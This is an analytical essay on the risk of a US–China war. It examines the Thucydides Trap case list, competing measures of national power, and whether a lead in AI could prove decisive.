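A stable nuclear balance might even encourage smaller wars. Glenn Snyder proposed this "stability–instability paradox" in 1965. If both governments are confident that neither would start a suicidal nuclear war, fear of escalation does less to deter them from a border raid or a naval clash. Jervis doubted that any government could be so confident, since a conventional war might get out of control.

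Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, models the opposite situation, in which one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Conventional war then becomes much less likely, because any fighting could set off that strike. Measures that make both arsenals safer from attack reduce the risk of a catastrophe but may therefore increase the risk of a limited war.

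Kargil is the standard example. A year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan, the weaker side, sent troops into Kargil, and India did not cross the line that divides Kashmir. But scholars disagree about why India held back. Bailo and Goldsmith quote one who attributes it to concern for world opinion, citing India's army chief at the time, and another who attributes it to Pakistan's bomb, but doubt that the available evidence can settle the matter.

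Bailo and Goldsmith instead estimated how much conflict there would have been without nuclear weapons. For each of three pairs (India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States), they combined other pairs of states into an artificial comparison pair, then compared conflict in the two after the real pair had gone nuclear. Only one of the three fitted the paradox. Bell and Miller likewise found that nuclear pairs were neither more nor less prone to low-level conflict.

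Nuclear states may prefer to fight through others. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) added indirect conflicts to the data and found them significantly more common between nuclear states. The evidence on individual states is less settled. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict when only one side had nuclear weapons, which they attribute to the wider ambitions of new nuclear powers. In *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, Suh (2023) reanalysed their data and found this emboldening effect fragile, but consistently found that other states were less likely to target a nuclear-armed one.

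### The case for a low-violence rivalry

Some scholars expect the contest between the United States and China to stay mostly below the level of war. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) argues that American decline is probably unavoidable but that the transition can be peaceful. It predicts a "tug-of-war rather than a gladiatorial battle", in which the two powers compete through sanctions, export controls, international institutions and proxy conflicts.

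They also see two restraints on war besides nuclear deterrence. They think modern conventional weapons favour the defender, as Russia's failure to win quickly in Ukraine suggests, so leaders can no longer hope for a short, victorious war. They also note that smaller states are reluctant to join either side's military alliance, unlike in the European alliances of the past.

The point about defence is weaker than it looks. He and colleagues themselves note that European leaders before 1914 believed that attacking first gave an advantage, although the weapons of the time favoured defence. That mistake helped start the First World War, so what matters is whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe that defence has the advantage. An invasion across the Taiwan Strait would also differ greatly from a land war in Ukraine.

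He and colleagues do not rule out a regional war over Taiwan that involves both countries, but they think it would probably not grow into a full-scale war for world leadership. Such a regional war could easily pass the Correlates of War threshold. Their argument therefore supports a low estimate for nuclear or world war, but it doesn't justify a near-zero estimate for a US–China war of any kind.

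They write that a technological breakthrough could overturn their forecast if it gave a single power a "foolproof offensive capability". They consider this unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies, including AI, spread too quickly for one power to monopolize them.

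## Were the sixteen Harvard cases chosen and coded correctly?

Nuclear weapons could have ended a pattern of war between rising and ruling powers only if the pattern existed. The best-known evidence for it is Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 rivalries. Critics say his team used vague terms, left out some cases, included others that do not fit, merged separate wars and ignored other causes.

The political scientist Steve Chan made most of these objections in his 2020 book *Thucydides's Trap?*. DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) debated the book with him in *H-Diplo*. One of them, the war scholar Jack Levy, called the book the most thorough critique of Allison so far.

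### Who was ruling and who was rising?

Chan (2021) points out in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* that Allison never explained how he decided which states were "ruling" and which "rising". For example, the Soviet Union appears as a ruling power threatened by Germany in 1939 and as a rising power a few years later. Both labels are defensible, because the first describes its position in Europe and the second its position in the world. But a researcher who already knows that two states fought can usually find some region or field in which one was ahead and the other was catching up.

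Levy objects to this mixture of regional and worldwide contests, which he thinks follow different rules. States have usually formed coalitions against a power that threatened to dominate Europe, but rarely against the leading sea power. The contest between the United States and China could be either kind, since China might be seeking leadership of East Asia or of the world. Allison's list does not show which of the sixteen cases are the right precedents.

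The Belfer Center team also looks for fear of a rising power, not just a change in strength. This follows Thucydides, but it probably biases the list towards cases that ended in war, because historians have searched the archives for signs of fear much more thoroughly for the years before 1914 than for any peaceful decade.

### Six disputed cases

**The Crimean War (1853–56).** By 1853 Russia's army was much larger than the British and French armies combined, and both governments feared that Russia would take over the declining Ottoman Empire. But the Belfer Center, in its own summary of the case, calls Russia a "colossus with feet of clay" and says the war exposed Russia's backwardness. The case belongs on the list if a challenger only has to frighten the ruling powers, but not if it must also be able to displace them. Chan criticized Allison for omitting this war, but accepted the correction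 after Yuan-kang Wang, another contributor to the debate, pointed out that it was Allison's eighth case.

**France and Prussia (1870–71).** This case is one of the best fits. Prussia's population grew from a third of France's in 1820 to almost four-fifths in 1870, mostly through annexations in the 1860s, and its iron and steel output rose from half of France's to more than France's in ten years. Levy and Chan question the case's place in tests of Organski's theory because neither state was challenging Britain's global leadership, but Allison's rules allow regional contests. It is harder to say whether the shift in power caused the war. Bismarck wanted to frighten the southern German states into joining Prussia, and he might have sought a war for that reason even if French power had not been declining.

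The Belfer Center team treats Japan's wars against China (1894–95) and Russia (1904–05) as one case. Separating them would make the tally 13 of 17. The wars also had different origins. Japan fought China for control of Korea. Russia, France and Germany then forced Japan to return territory it had won in Manchuria, and Japan spent years preparing to fight Russia. Merging the wars hides the possibility that the first helped cause the second.

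**Britain and Germany (1914).** Critics accept that this was a great-power war during a shift in power, but they think Allison chose the wrong pair of rivals. Levy notes that the naval race was largely over by 1912 and that relations had improved. Germany's main worry was Russia. The Belfer Center describes Germany and Russia as a "second Thucydides Trap", but Levy thinks Allison's book treats that rivalry as an afterthought.

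Changing the pair would leave the tally at 12 of 16 but reverse Germany's role. Germany would become the established power that feared a rising neighbour, which is how bargaining theorists have long described it. Chan, following Copeland, reads Germany's 1941 attack on the Soviet Union the same way, although Allison's team lists the Soviet Union among the ruling powers in that case. If Chan is right, the two world wars are better evidence about preventive war by strong states than about ambitious challengers.

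**The United States and Japan (1941).** Japan was trying to replace an American-backed order in East Asia, and its navy was a serious rival in the Pacific. But the American economy was roughly five times as large, so Japan was never close to overtaking the United States. Patrick Rhamey, who defends power transition theory in DiCicco and colleagues, does not consider the case relevant to whether challengers fight when they overtake a dominant power. The American oil embargo also strongly influenced Japan's decision to go to war. The case shows how a rivalry can turn violent, but it is a poor example of one state displacing another.

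Chan finds it odd to call Britain and France the ruling powers in the case of Germany after 1990. West Germany already had a larger economy than either by 1970, all three were allies, and the United States guaranteed their security. This is the weakest case on the list and one of only four without war, so removing it would raise the share that ended in war to 12 of 15, or 80 per cent.

A seventh case, Portugal and Spain, gets too little attention. The Belfer Center team codes it as peaceful, although Portugal fought Isabella and Ferdinand, whose marriage joined Castile and Aragon, from 1475 to 1479. The team explains in a footnote that Portugal was trying to gain Castile by inheritance rather than to stop its rise. But the team counts the wars of the Spanish and Austrian successions as part of the rivalry between France and Britain. If the war of the 1470s also counted, the tally would be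 13 wars in 16 cases.

### Rivalries missing from the list

Most critics look for peaceful transitions that Allison missed. Chan notes that since the Second World War, Germany's economy has overtaken Russia's, Japan's has overtaken Britain's, France's and Germany's, and China's has overtaken all five. None of these changes led to war. Hanania makes a similar argument in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, though one of his examples, Germany's rise relative to its European neighbours, is already on Allison's list.

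In a *Book Review Roundtable* on Allison's book, Rosemary Foot adds that Japan overtook the Soviet Union too. Her best example is Japan's challenge to the United States from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. In 1990, 68 per cent of Americans thought Japan's economy was a bigger threat than the Soviet military. The American and Japanese governments reviewed their defence policies in 1995 and agreed on closer military cooperation in 1997. However, Japan had no independent means of fighting the United States, so its restraint is weak evidence of what China would do.

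The list also omits some wars. Chan names the Spanish–American War of 1898 and the Opium Wars, in which Britain defeated a China that had recently had the world's largest economy. Levy mentions the seventeenth-century shift from Spanish to French dominance in Europe. The Belfer Center's own summary of an earlier case describes a "rising France" facing Philip IV of Spain, and the two countries fought from 1635 to 1659, but the list has no entry for them. Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866, which settled who would lead Germany, is another obvious candidate.

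These omissions cast doubt on the team's claim to have collected every case. But the team missed wars as well as peaceful transitions, so the omissions do not show that it picked cases to make war look common.

### Other causes of war

Even a perfect list of cases would not show that shifts in power caused the wars on it. Hanania calls this problem omitted variable bias, meaning that something Allison did not measure may have caused both the rivalry and the war, or the war alone. Chan suggests several candidates, including arms races, old rivalries, rigid alliances and borders. He thinks a shift in power is most dangerous when these are also present, and much less dangerous without them.

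The Belfer Center reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 met its criteria. Most wars therefore had other causes, or at least did not involve a major rising and ruling power. A rare condition can still be very dangerous when it occurs, so this does not refute Allison. Levy makes the same point against critics who consider it decisive that some wars happen without power transitions and some transitions happen without war.

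Critics also complain that Allison misread Thucydides. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017) goes furthest, claiming that the classicists Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian had long ago proved that no such trap exists in the Greek text. Misenheimer (2019), in *Thucydides’ Other “Traps”*, welcomes the attention to Thucydides but thinks Allison's metaphor oversimplifies the origins of the war and is no use for prediction. The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner, whom Chan quotes, stresses that events could easily have gone another way. In his reading, Athens was ruined by its own overambition, not by a rival that overtook it.

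The Peloponnesian War is not one of the sixteen cases, so explaining it differently doesn't change the count, but it does affect the advice people draw from the war. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* argues that alliances explain the war better than a shift in power, because allies can draw a great power into a fight it did not choose. On that reading, Washington's main concern should be its commitments in Asia. Platias and Trigkas (2021) think both sides went to war deliberately over conflicting goals, rather than through unintended escalation. If they are right, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would help less than Allison hopes.

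### Allison's replies

Allison answered his critics in an appendix to *Destined for War* called "Seven Straw Men". The fifth objection is that sixteen cases are too few to support general laws or be useful to social scientists. His answer, which Hanania quotes, begins "Agreed".

Hanania thinks this concedes too much, because Allison also wrote in *The Atlantic* that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". This criticism is fair, since "more likely than not" is a claim about probability.

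Some other criticisms of Allison are weaker. He has never claimed that war is inevitable, and Wang points out in DiCicco and colleagues that his book discusses emotion and choice at length, though Chan claims it ignores them. Wang sees the trap as a rough guide rather than a theory, and thinks talking about it could make leaders more careful rather than causing war.

The Belfer Center invites readers to propose missing cases. This is reasonable for an unfinished project, but hard to reconcile with publishing a headline figure. Despite years of suggestions, the tally has stayed at 12 of 16 since it last changed in 2015.

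### The New York University replication

Graduate students and faculty at New York University set out to replicate the Harvard study and last updated their results in September 2025. They kept its research question, hypothesis, variables and method, and say they also used the same literature. Like the Harvard team, they concluded that such rivalries are likely to end in war.

This is a weak test because it repeats the study with the same rules and sources. It can catch clerical errors and misreadings of the sources, but it cannot show whether the rules are sensible or the historians were right. Both teams' results depend heavily on *The New Cambridge Modern History*, so any bias in that work would affect both. The replicators also knew Harvard's answers before they began.

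The NYU group's criticisms are more useful than its result. The group notes that Harvard never formally defined a ruling or a rising power. It would also prefer to measure the quality of relations between two states, not only whether they fought, because tension builds long before a war. This would let researchers distinguish the friendly transition between Britain and the United States from the Cold War; Harvard codes both the same way.

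NYU's researchers wrongly say both studies show that no such wars have occurred in the "post-Westphalian era", which began with the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Nine of Harvard's twelve violent rivalries had all their wars after 1648, from the Anglo-Dutch Wars to the Second World War. A tenth, between the Habsburgs and the Ottomans, included a war from 1683 to 1699. The claim would be true of Harvard's list for the period since 1945, which may be what the researchers meant.

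### A recount

The table applies five other rules to the Harvard list. Each row changes only what it describes and otherwise keeps Harvard's coding.

| Rule | Ended in war | Began before 1945 | Began after 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's list | 12 of 16 (75%) | 12 of 14 | 0 of 2 |
| Count every pair of ruling and rising powers separately | 16 of 21 (76%) | 16 of 18 | 0 of 3 |
| Count the Second World War once | 11 of 15 (73%) | 11 of 13 | 0 of 2 |
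| Drop challengers that stayed far weaker overall (Sweden, Japan twice, the Soviet Union) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 9 of 11 | 0 of 1 |
| Add four missing rivalries that led to war (Britain–China, United States–Spain, France–Spain, Prussia–Austria) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 18 | 0 of 2 |
| Add those four and eleven peaceful cases named by Chan and Foot (ten overtakings, and Japan's challenge to the United States) | 16 of 31 (52%) | 16 of 18 | 0 of 13 |

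Splitting, merging and dropping cases hardly changes the share that ended in war, so most of the arguments about individual wars matter more for explaining those wars than for the headline figure. Counting peaceful shifts in economic strength changes it much more. Adding the eleven peaceful cases without the four missing wars would lower the share from 12 of 16 to 12 of 27, or 44 per cent.

Allison's team counts Britain and France as ruling powers in the German case. This weakens the objection he could make that most of the eleven do not belong because a country like Britain was no longer a ruling power when China's economy passed it. If Britain and France qualify, it is hard to see why Japan, which had the largest economy in East Asia until China overtook it in 2010, does not. To be consistent, Allison would have to either drop the German case, which raises his figure from 75 to 80 per cent,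 or admit many others like it, which lowers it to around half.

Under every rule in the table, between 82 and 89 per cent of the rivalries that began before 1945 led to war, and none of those that began later has. The second result is more secure. The pre-1945 figure is probably too high, because critics have looked for peaceful overtakings mainly in the recent past. The United States, for example, passed France and Russia in total output during the nineteenth century without fighting either. In Houweling and Siccama's data, which rely on a numerical index instead of historians' judgements, only 46 per cent of overtaking pairs fought in periods of about twenty years. The evidence therefore supports the claim that war was common when one great power overtook another before 1945, but not that it was the usual result.

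A blind recoding could settle some of the remaining disagreements. Researchers would first publish a numerical rule for what counts as a rapid shift in power and apply it to every pair of great powers since 1500, so that no one could add or drop a case after seeing how it ended. Historians would then read summaries that left out the states' names and stopped before the outcome, and judge whether one state was threatening to displace the other. A separate group would record which pairs fought.

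The organizers would also need to compare the historians' rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance. Two people who each labelled a random three-quarters of the cases as genuine challenges would agree on about 63 per cent of them (0.75² + 0.25²).

This would show how far the labels "ruling" and "rising" depend on knowing that a war followed. It would work better for Sweden in 1630 than for Germany in 1914, because any historian would recognize the German case even with the names removed. It could not show why the wars happened. For the centuries before reliable statistics, the numerical rule would have to use rough estimates of population and output.

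## Is China overtaking the United States?

The rate at which power transitions have ended in war applies to the United States and China only if they are going through one. Under Allison's loose definition they are, because China has risen fast enough to alarm the United States. The strict definition requires China to have at least 80 per cent of American strength, so the answer depends on how strength is measured. By one common measure China has more than one and a half times American strength, and by another it has about a tenth.

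In *So What About a Power Shift*, Chan attributes the difficulty of measuring power to the lack of an agreed concept of it: "one cannot begin to measure things until one knows what to measure". The usual indicators count tangible resources, such as steel and soldiers, which he distinguishes from a government's ability to carry out its policies.

### CINC: counting people and steel

CINC, the index behind most statistical studies of war, has six components. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* gives scores for every state from 1816 to 2022. Researchers work out a state's share of the world total for each component, then take the average:

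CINC = (*p* + *u* + *s* + *e* + *m* + *x*) / 6

Here the state's share of the world total is *p* for population, *u* for city dwellers, *s* for iron and steel output, *e* for energy use, *m* for soldiers and *x* for military spending.

By this measure China passed the United States in about 1995, when its economy was less than a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. This is because CINC rewards size. Three of its six components count people, and a conscript counts as much as a fighter pilot. Energy use is another component, so a factory that wastes coal raises its country's score.

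Steel has a particularly large effect on CINC scores. In 2022 China made about 54 per cent of the world's steel and the United States about 4 per cent, which alone puts China ahead by (54 − 4) / 6, or 8.3 percentage points. The United States accounted for about 39 per cent of the world's military spending and China for 13 per cent, which reduces China's lead by only 4.3 points. China's lead in steel therefore adds about twice as much to its score relative to the United States as the American lead in military spending takes away.

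The equal weights also make the index sensitive to errors. An early version of the data listed Russia with 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about 1 million. Correlates of War reports that correcting this one entry cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

### GDP at two sets of prices

Most power transition theorists now prefer gross domestic product (GDP), but economists can compare it in two ways. They can convert China's output into dollars at the market exchange rate, or value both countries' output at a common set of prices. The second method, purchasing-power parity (PPP), makes China's economy look much larger because many things cost less there.

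China's economy is smaller than America's at market exchange rates but larger at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences. At market rates, China's GDP was $19.4 trillion in 2025, $11.2 trillion less than America's, according to IMF figures in StatisticsTimes' *China GDP* (2026). China's share of world output had fallen to 16.6 per cent, from a record 18.5 per cent in 2021. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* quotes IMF projections for 2026 of about $20.7 trillion for China and $31.8 trillion for the United States. At PPP, DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* puts China's GDP at $41.2 trillion in 2025 and America's at $30.8 trillion.

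The table shows China's GDP as a percentage of America's. The figures for the three earlier years are approximate.

| Year | Market rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12 | 35 |
| 2010 | 40 | 80 |
| 2021 | 76 | 120 |
| 2025 | 63 | 134 |

At PPP, China entered the parity band around 2010, drew level with the United States in the middle of that decade and rose above the band in the early 2020s. At market rates, it came close to the band in 2021 and then fell back, although its economy kept growing faster than America's in real terms. A rise of about 23 per cent in the yuan would lift China from 65 to 80 per cent of American GDP, the bottom of the band, without any increase in its output, and it seems odd to let a currency movement decide whether a power transition has begun.

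PPP is the better guide to what a government can get for its spending at home, such as on soldiers' pay and ships from its own yards. Market exchange rates matter more for buying oil and foreign chips and for lending to friendly governments. PPP probably overstates China's strength in advanced weapons, because low prices for everyday services such as haircuts raise China's PPP figure without making jet engines cheaper.

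New forecasts no longer show China's GDP overtaking that of the United States at market exchange rates, according to *BIP-Vergleich zeigt* (2026), a German financial news report from October. The report lists exchange rates and AI among the reasons.

### Beckley's net measure

Michael Beckley, whose peaking-power thesis depends on China falling behind, thinks GDP and CINC measure the wrong thing because they add up a country's resources without subtracting what it spends on feeding, policing and protecting its own people. As ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled* explains, Beckley's 2018 book proposes a balance sheet of assets and liabilities instead. No one has such accounts for every country, so he approximates them by multiplying GDP by GDP per head. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who thought a nation's strength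 lay in some combination of GDP and GDP per head.

The IMF estimates for 2025 in StatisticsTimes show how it works. These are slightly older than the figures above.

| | United States | China | China as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, market rates | $30.5 trillion | $19.2 trillion | 63 |
| GDP per head, market rates | $89,105 | $13,687 | 15 |
| Net power, market rates | | | 10 |
| GDP, PPP | $30.5 trillion | $40.7 trillion | 133 |
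| GDP per head, PPP | $89,105 | $28,978 | 33 |
| Net power, PPP | | | 43 |

Even with GDP measured at PPP, China has less than half of America's net power. China has 4.1 times as many people, so its net power as a share of America's is *r*² / 4.1, where *r* is China's GDP divided by America's. China would need about 1.8 times America's GDP to reach the 80 per cent line, and about twice America's GDP to draw level. If China grew by 5 per cent a year and the United States by 2.5 per cent, China would reach the 80 per cent line in about 13 years.

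The measure explains some history that GDP cannot, such as Britain's victory over a much more populous China in the Opium Wars. But multiplying by income per head is a crude way to subtract costs. If half of China's people vanished and its output stayed the same, its score would double. The formula also assumes that poverty reduces a state's power at the same rate everywhere, though an authoritarian government can spend heavily on missiles while many of its citizens remain poor.

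### Technology and command of the commons

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in a 2015/16 article in *International Security*, also thought GDP overstated China's power, but for a different reason. Earlier challengers, such as Germany before 1914, were about as technologically advanced as the leader, but China was growing from a much lower level, and many of its high-technology exports consisted largely of imported parts. Modern weapons also take decades to develop and learn to use, so a state can no longer turn wealth into military strength as quickly as Germany did in the 1930s.

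Brooks and Wohlforth's military argument relies on "command of the commons", Barry Posen's term for the ability to use the seas, skies and space far more freely than any rival and to deny them to others. The United States had this command because of its nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers, satellites and overseas bases. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that China was on its way to becoming a superpower but was still far from being America's equal.

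A decade later, the technological half of this argument looks weaker because the American lead in AI models is now measured in months. The military half holds up better worldwide than near China's coast, where land-based missiles and aircraft can threaten American ships. Lind (2024) disagrees about the overall balance, arguing that the world again has two superpowers. The Soviet Union was a superpower without reaching parity with the United States, and China can be one too.

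### The Asia Power Index

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, combines many of these elements in its yearly Asia Power Index. *Asia Power Index 2025 Key Findings Report* (Patton and Sato, 2025) describes eight measures built from 131 indicators. Four cover resources: economic capability, military capability, resilience and future resources. The other four cover influence within Asia through trade, defence ties, diplomacy and culture.

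The United States scores 78.9 and China 73.6 in the 2026 Asia Power Index, according to *China narrows US lead in Asia power index* (Shen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The gap of 5.3 points is the smallest since the index began in 2018. It narrowed entirely because the American score fell from 80.4 in 2025. China's score also slipped, from 73.7. Shen quotes Lowy as attributing the change "more to Washington's missteps than Beijing's advances".

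Many of those missteps were diplomatic. Marston and Sato's *United States stumbles* (2026) reports that America's score for diplomatic influence fell by 6 points to 76.7, its largest drop so far, after the war with Iran, new tariffs and withdrawals from international bodies. The war also used up American weapons and drew forces away from Asia. Ng's *China closes military gap with US, reshaping balance of power in Asia* (2026) reports that the military gap is the narrowest since 2018, though the United States still leads. Analysts in CNA's *The US-China power gap is narrowing in Asia* (2026) doubt that Beijing gains whatever influence Washington loses.

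This differs from the transitions Organski had in mind, which came from decades of industrial growth. A new president could repair relations with allies within a few years, and factories could refill the stockpiles. The longer military trend fits Organski's theory better. Patton and Sato found that by 2025 the American lead in military capability had shrunk to two-thirds of its 2017 size.

China's 2026 score on the Lowy index is 93 per cent of America's. Lowy scores each country by its position between the weakest and strongest performers on each indicator, so the score does not mean that China has 93 per cent of America's power. The 80 per cent rule for parity was made for GDP and doesn't apply to an index of this kind.

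### Do the measures predict anything?

One way to choose between measures of power is by how well they predict who wins a dispute. Kenkel and Carroll (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested the capability ratio, which is one state's CINC score divided by the two states' combined score. It predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes barely better than random guessing.

Kenkel and Carroll then used machine learning to find better ways to combine the same data. Their Dispute Outcome Expectations score was about ten times as good as the ratio of CINC scores at predicting how disputes end. Much of the ratio's weakness therefore comes from CINC's formula, which gives steel and soldiers the same weight in 1850 and 2000. When they used their score to repeat a 2008 study of power and conflict, they reached a different conclusion from the original.

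Beckley reports that net power also correctly predicts the winners of wars and disputes more often than GDP or CINC does. But a measure that predicts who would win does not necessarily predict whether two states will fight, because governments find it easier to settle when both can judge their chances of winning.

The choice of measure also changes which past power transitions scholars count. Carsten Rauch compared GDP and CINC in "Challenging the Power Consensus" (2017) and found that they do not identify the same transitions, although scholars often treat them as interchangeable. For example, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s by CINC, but its GDP was never much more than half of America's. The Cold War therefore includes a peaceful overtaking if power is measured by CINC, but not if it is measured by GDP.

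The choice of measure also changes the date of an overtaking. America's economy outgrew Britain's in the 1870s, but on the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) the United States passed Britain only in the 1890s. The Venezuelan crisis of 1895 therefore came either about twenty years after the overtaking or at almost the same time.

### Where AI would enter the sums

None of these measures includes AI directly. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that the theory can account for AI without a new component, because AI could change all three components of power it already includes: population, economic output and political capacity. Political capacity means how much of a country's resources its government can raise and direct. The paper's argument is conceptual, and it does not estimate the size of these effects.

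In the theory these inputs multiply one another, so the country with the better AI models need not gain the most power. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI raises output per head by 10 per cent in the United States and by 5 per cent in China. China loses ground economically. But suppose AI also helps Chinese officials collect taxes and direct industry, so that they can mobilize 24 per cent of output instead of 20, while the American share stays the same. China's relative strength then rises by about 15 per cent (1.05 / 1.10 × 1.2 = 1.145).

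Population is the hardest input to adjust. If software can do the work of engineers and clerks, China's large workforce would be less of an advantage and its decline less of a problem. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a technology think tank at Georgetown University, argues more broadly that major innovations change the value of what states already own. Railways, for example, favoured countries rich in the raw materials for steel. Algorithms that need large amounts of data might likewise favour authoritarian states that already keep detailed records on their citizens.

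An index designed for the industrial age could therefore be badly misleading. If computing power for AI replaced steel in CINC and, hypothetically, the United States had 70 per cent of the world's supply and China 15 per cent, China's 8.3-point advantage from steel would become a 9.2-point disadvantage. That 17.5-point swing would more than erase China's overall lead, which was between eight and ten points in the 2010s.

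### Does the contest count as a transition?

| Measure | Leader | China as % of US | Has China reached parity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CINC | China | Over 150 | Yes, and passed the United States in about 1995 |
| GDP, PPP (2025) | China | 134 | Yes, and passed the United States in the mid-2010s |
| GDP, market rates (2026) | United States | 65 | No |
| Net power, PPP (2025) | United States | 43 | No |
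| Net power, market rates (2025) | United States | 10 | No |
| Technology and command of the commons | United States | No single figure | No |
| Asia Power Index (2026) | United States | 93 (scores only) | Close, but the 80 per cent rule does not apply |

A forecaster has to use the same measure for the present case as for the past ones, because the choice of measure can change the forecast. Organski and Kugler's test compared countries by total output. If that is measured as GDP at market rates, the United States and China belong among the unequal pairs, none of which fought (0 of 4). If it is measured as GDP at PPP, the two countries belong among the overtaking pairs, half of which fought (5 of 10).

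A third answer, based on CINC, is that China overtook the United States in about 1995. If so, the twenty-year period that Houweling and Siccama studied ended a decade ago without a war, and the rate for overtaking pairs no longer applies to the two countries.

PPP is the most defensible measure for comparison with the older cases, because historians' estimates of nineteenth-century output also use common prices. By that measure, China's total output has already overtaken that of the United States. But China remains far poorer per head and weaker outside its own region, so it has not displaced the United States in the way described by power transition theory. The rate of war among pairs of states in which one overtook the other is therefore better treated as an upper estimate for the US–China case than as the starting point.

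## Could a lead in AI be decisive?

If AI changes the balance of power between the United States and China over decades, as steel did, the usual measures of power will have time to reflect the change. Those measures would be a poor guide if a lead of a few months could grow large enough for one country to impose its will on the other.

### The gap in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests of AI models into a single score. By that measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of 7. The newest models in this comparison date from December 2025.

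More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies sell access to. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison is a reasonable guide to the gap between the US and China, though it leaves out Chinese firms' closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December, because it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. American companies may also have reached the same score earlier with unreleased models.

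Other tests give longer lags. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models are four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Secret tests are probably the better guide, since a company can train its model on public questions, deliberately or not.

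The size of the gap in ability is even less certain. For much of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent in October. Late that month the testing company Artificial Analysis made its main index harder. On the new version, Kimi scores 47 and the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65, a gap of 28 per cent, according to 凤凰网. On the company's other index, which Raschka used, the gap between the same two models is 8 per cent.

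The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI reports that the leading score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points and four months since January 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months, so the leading models have probably improved faster than that this year. If their progress keeps accelerating, China could stay four months behind while the gap in ability widens.

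### Chips, electricity and adoption

The American lead is much larger in computing capacity, which companies need to train models, try out new ideas and run the copies of the models that do the work. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that neither country can dominate AI, but he considers computing power the most significant American advantage. By his figures, American firms have about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 per cent.

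China's advantage is in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States. In an October essay for *Foreign Affairs*, published in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt describe the two countries as mirror images. The United States has the best chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals, while China has plentiful power and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips. They think the winner may be whoever can afford to keep competing. That is a problem for the US government, which in 2024 paid slightly more in interest ($881 billion) than it spent on defence.

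No one can yet replace TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. The American lead in AI therefore depends on factories on an island that China claims, and a war over Taiwan could destroy that lead.

Adoption is the hardest to compare, because surveys count anything from asking an AI an occasional question to redesigning a factory around it. American firms sell far more AI software and cloud services abroad than Chinese firms do. But China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and the United States about 6 per cent, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The Chinese government wants 70 per cent of the country to be using AI agents and devices by 2027.

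### How a lead of months could grow

The argument that a lead in AI could be decisive starts with AI that does AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a similar one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A company whose model could do the work of its best researchers could run thousands of copies day and night. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. If a rival three months behind did not also speed up, it would soon be behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

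Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much work, it takes three-quarters as long (1.5 / 2), and progress keeps accelerating. If it needs three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows. Researchers have not measured this well enough to say which case is closer to the truth. Experiments also need chips, and AI systems doing research cannot get more of them just by thinking faster.

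Qi Ruifeng, an AI entrepreneur writing for 凤凰网, suspects that AI self-improvement is already helping to reopen the American lead. That is possible, but the change could also be due to the harder test, the timing of new releases and American efforts to stop copying.

Economic growth could widen the lead too. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, asked in 2025 whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one a year ahead stays ahead by the same ratio. That ratio grows if AI and robots can build more AI and robots, so that each doubling of output takes less time than the one before.

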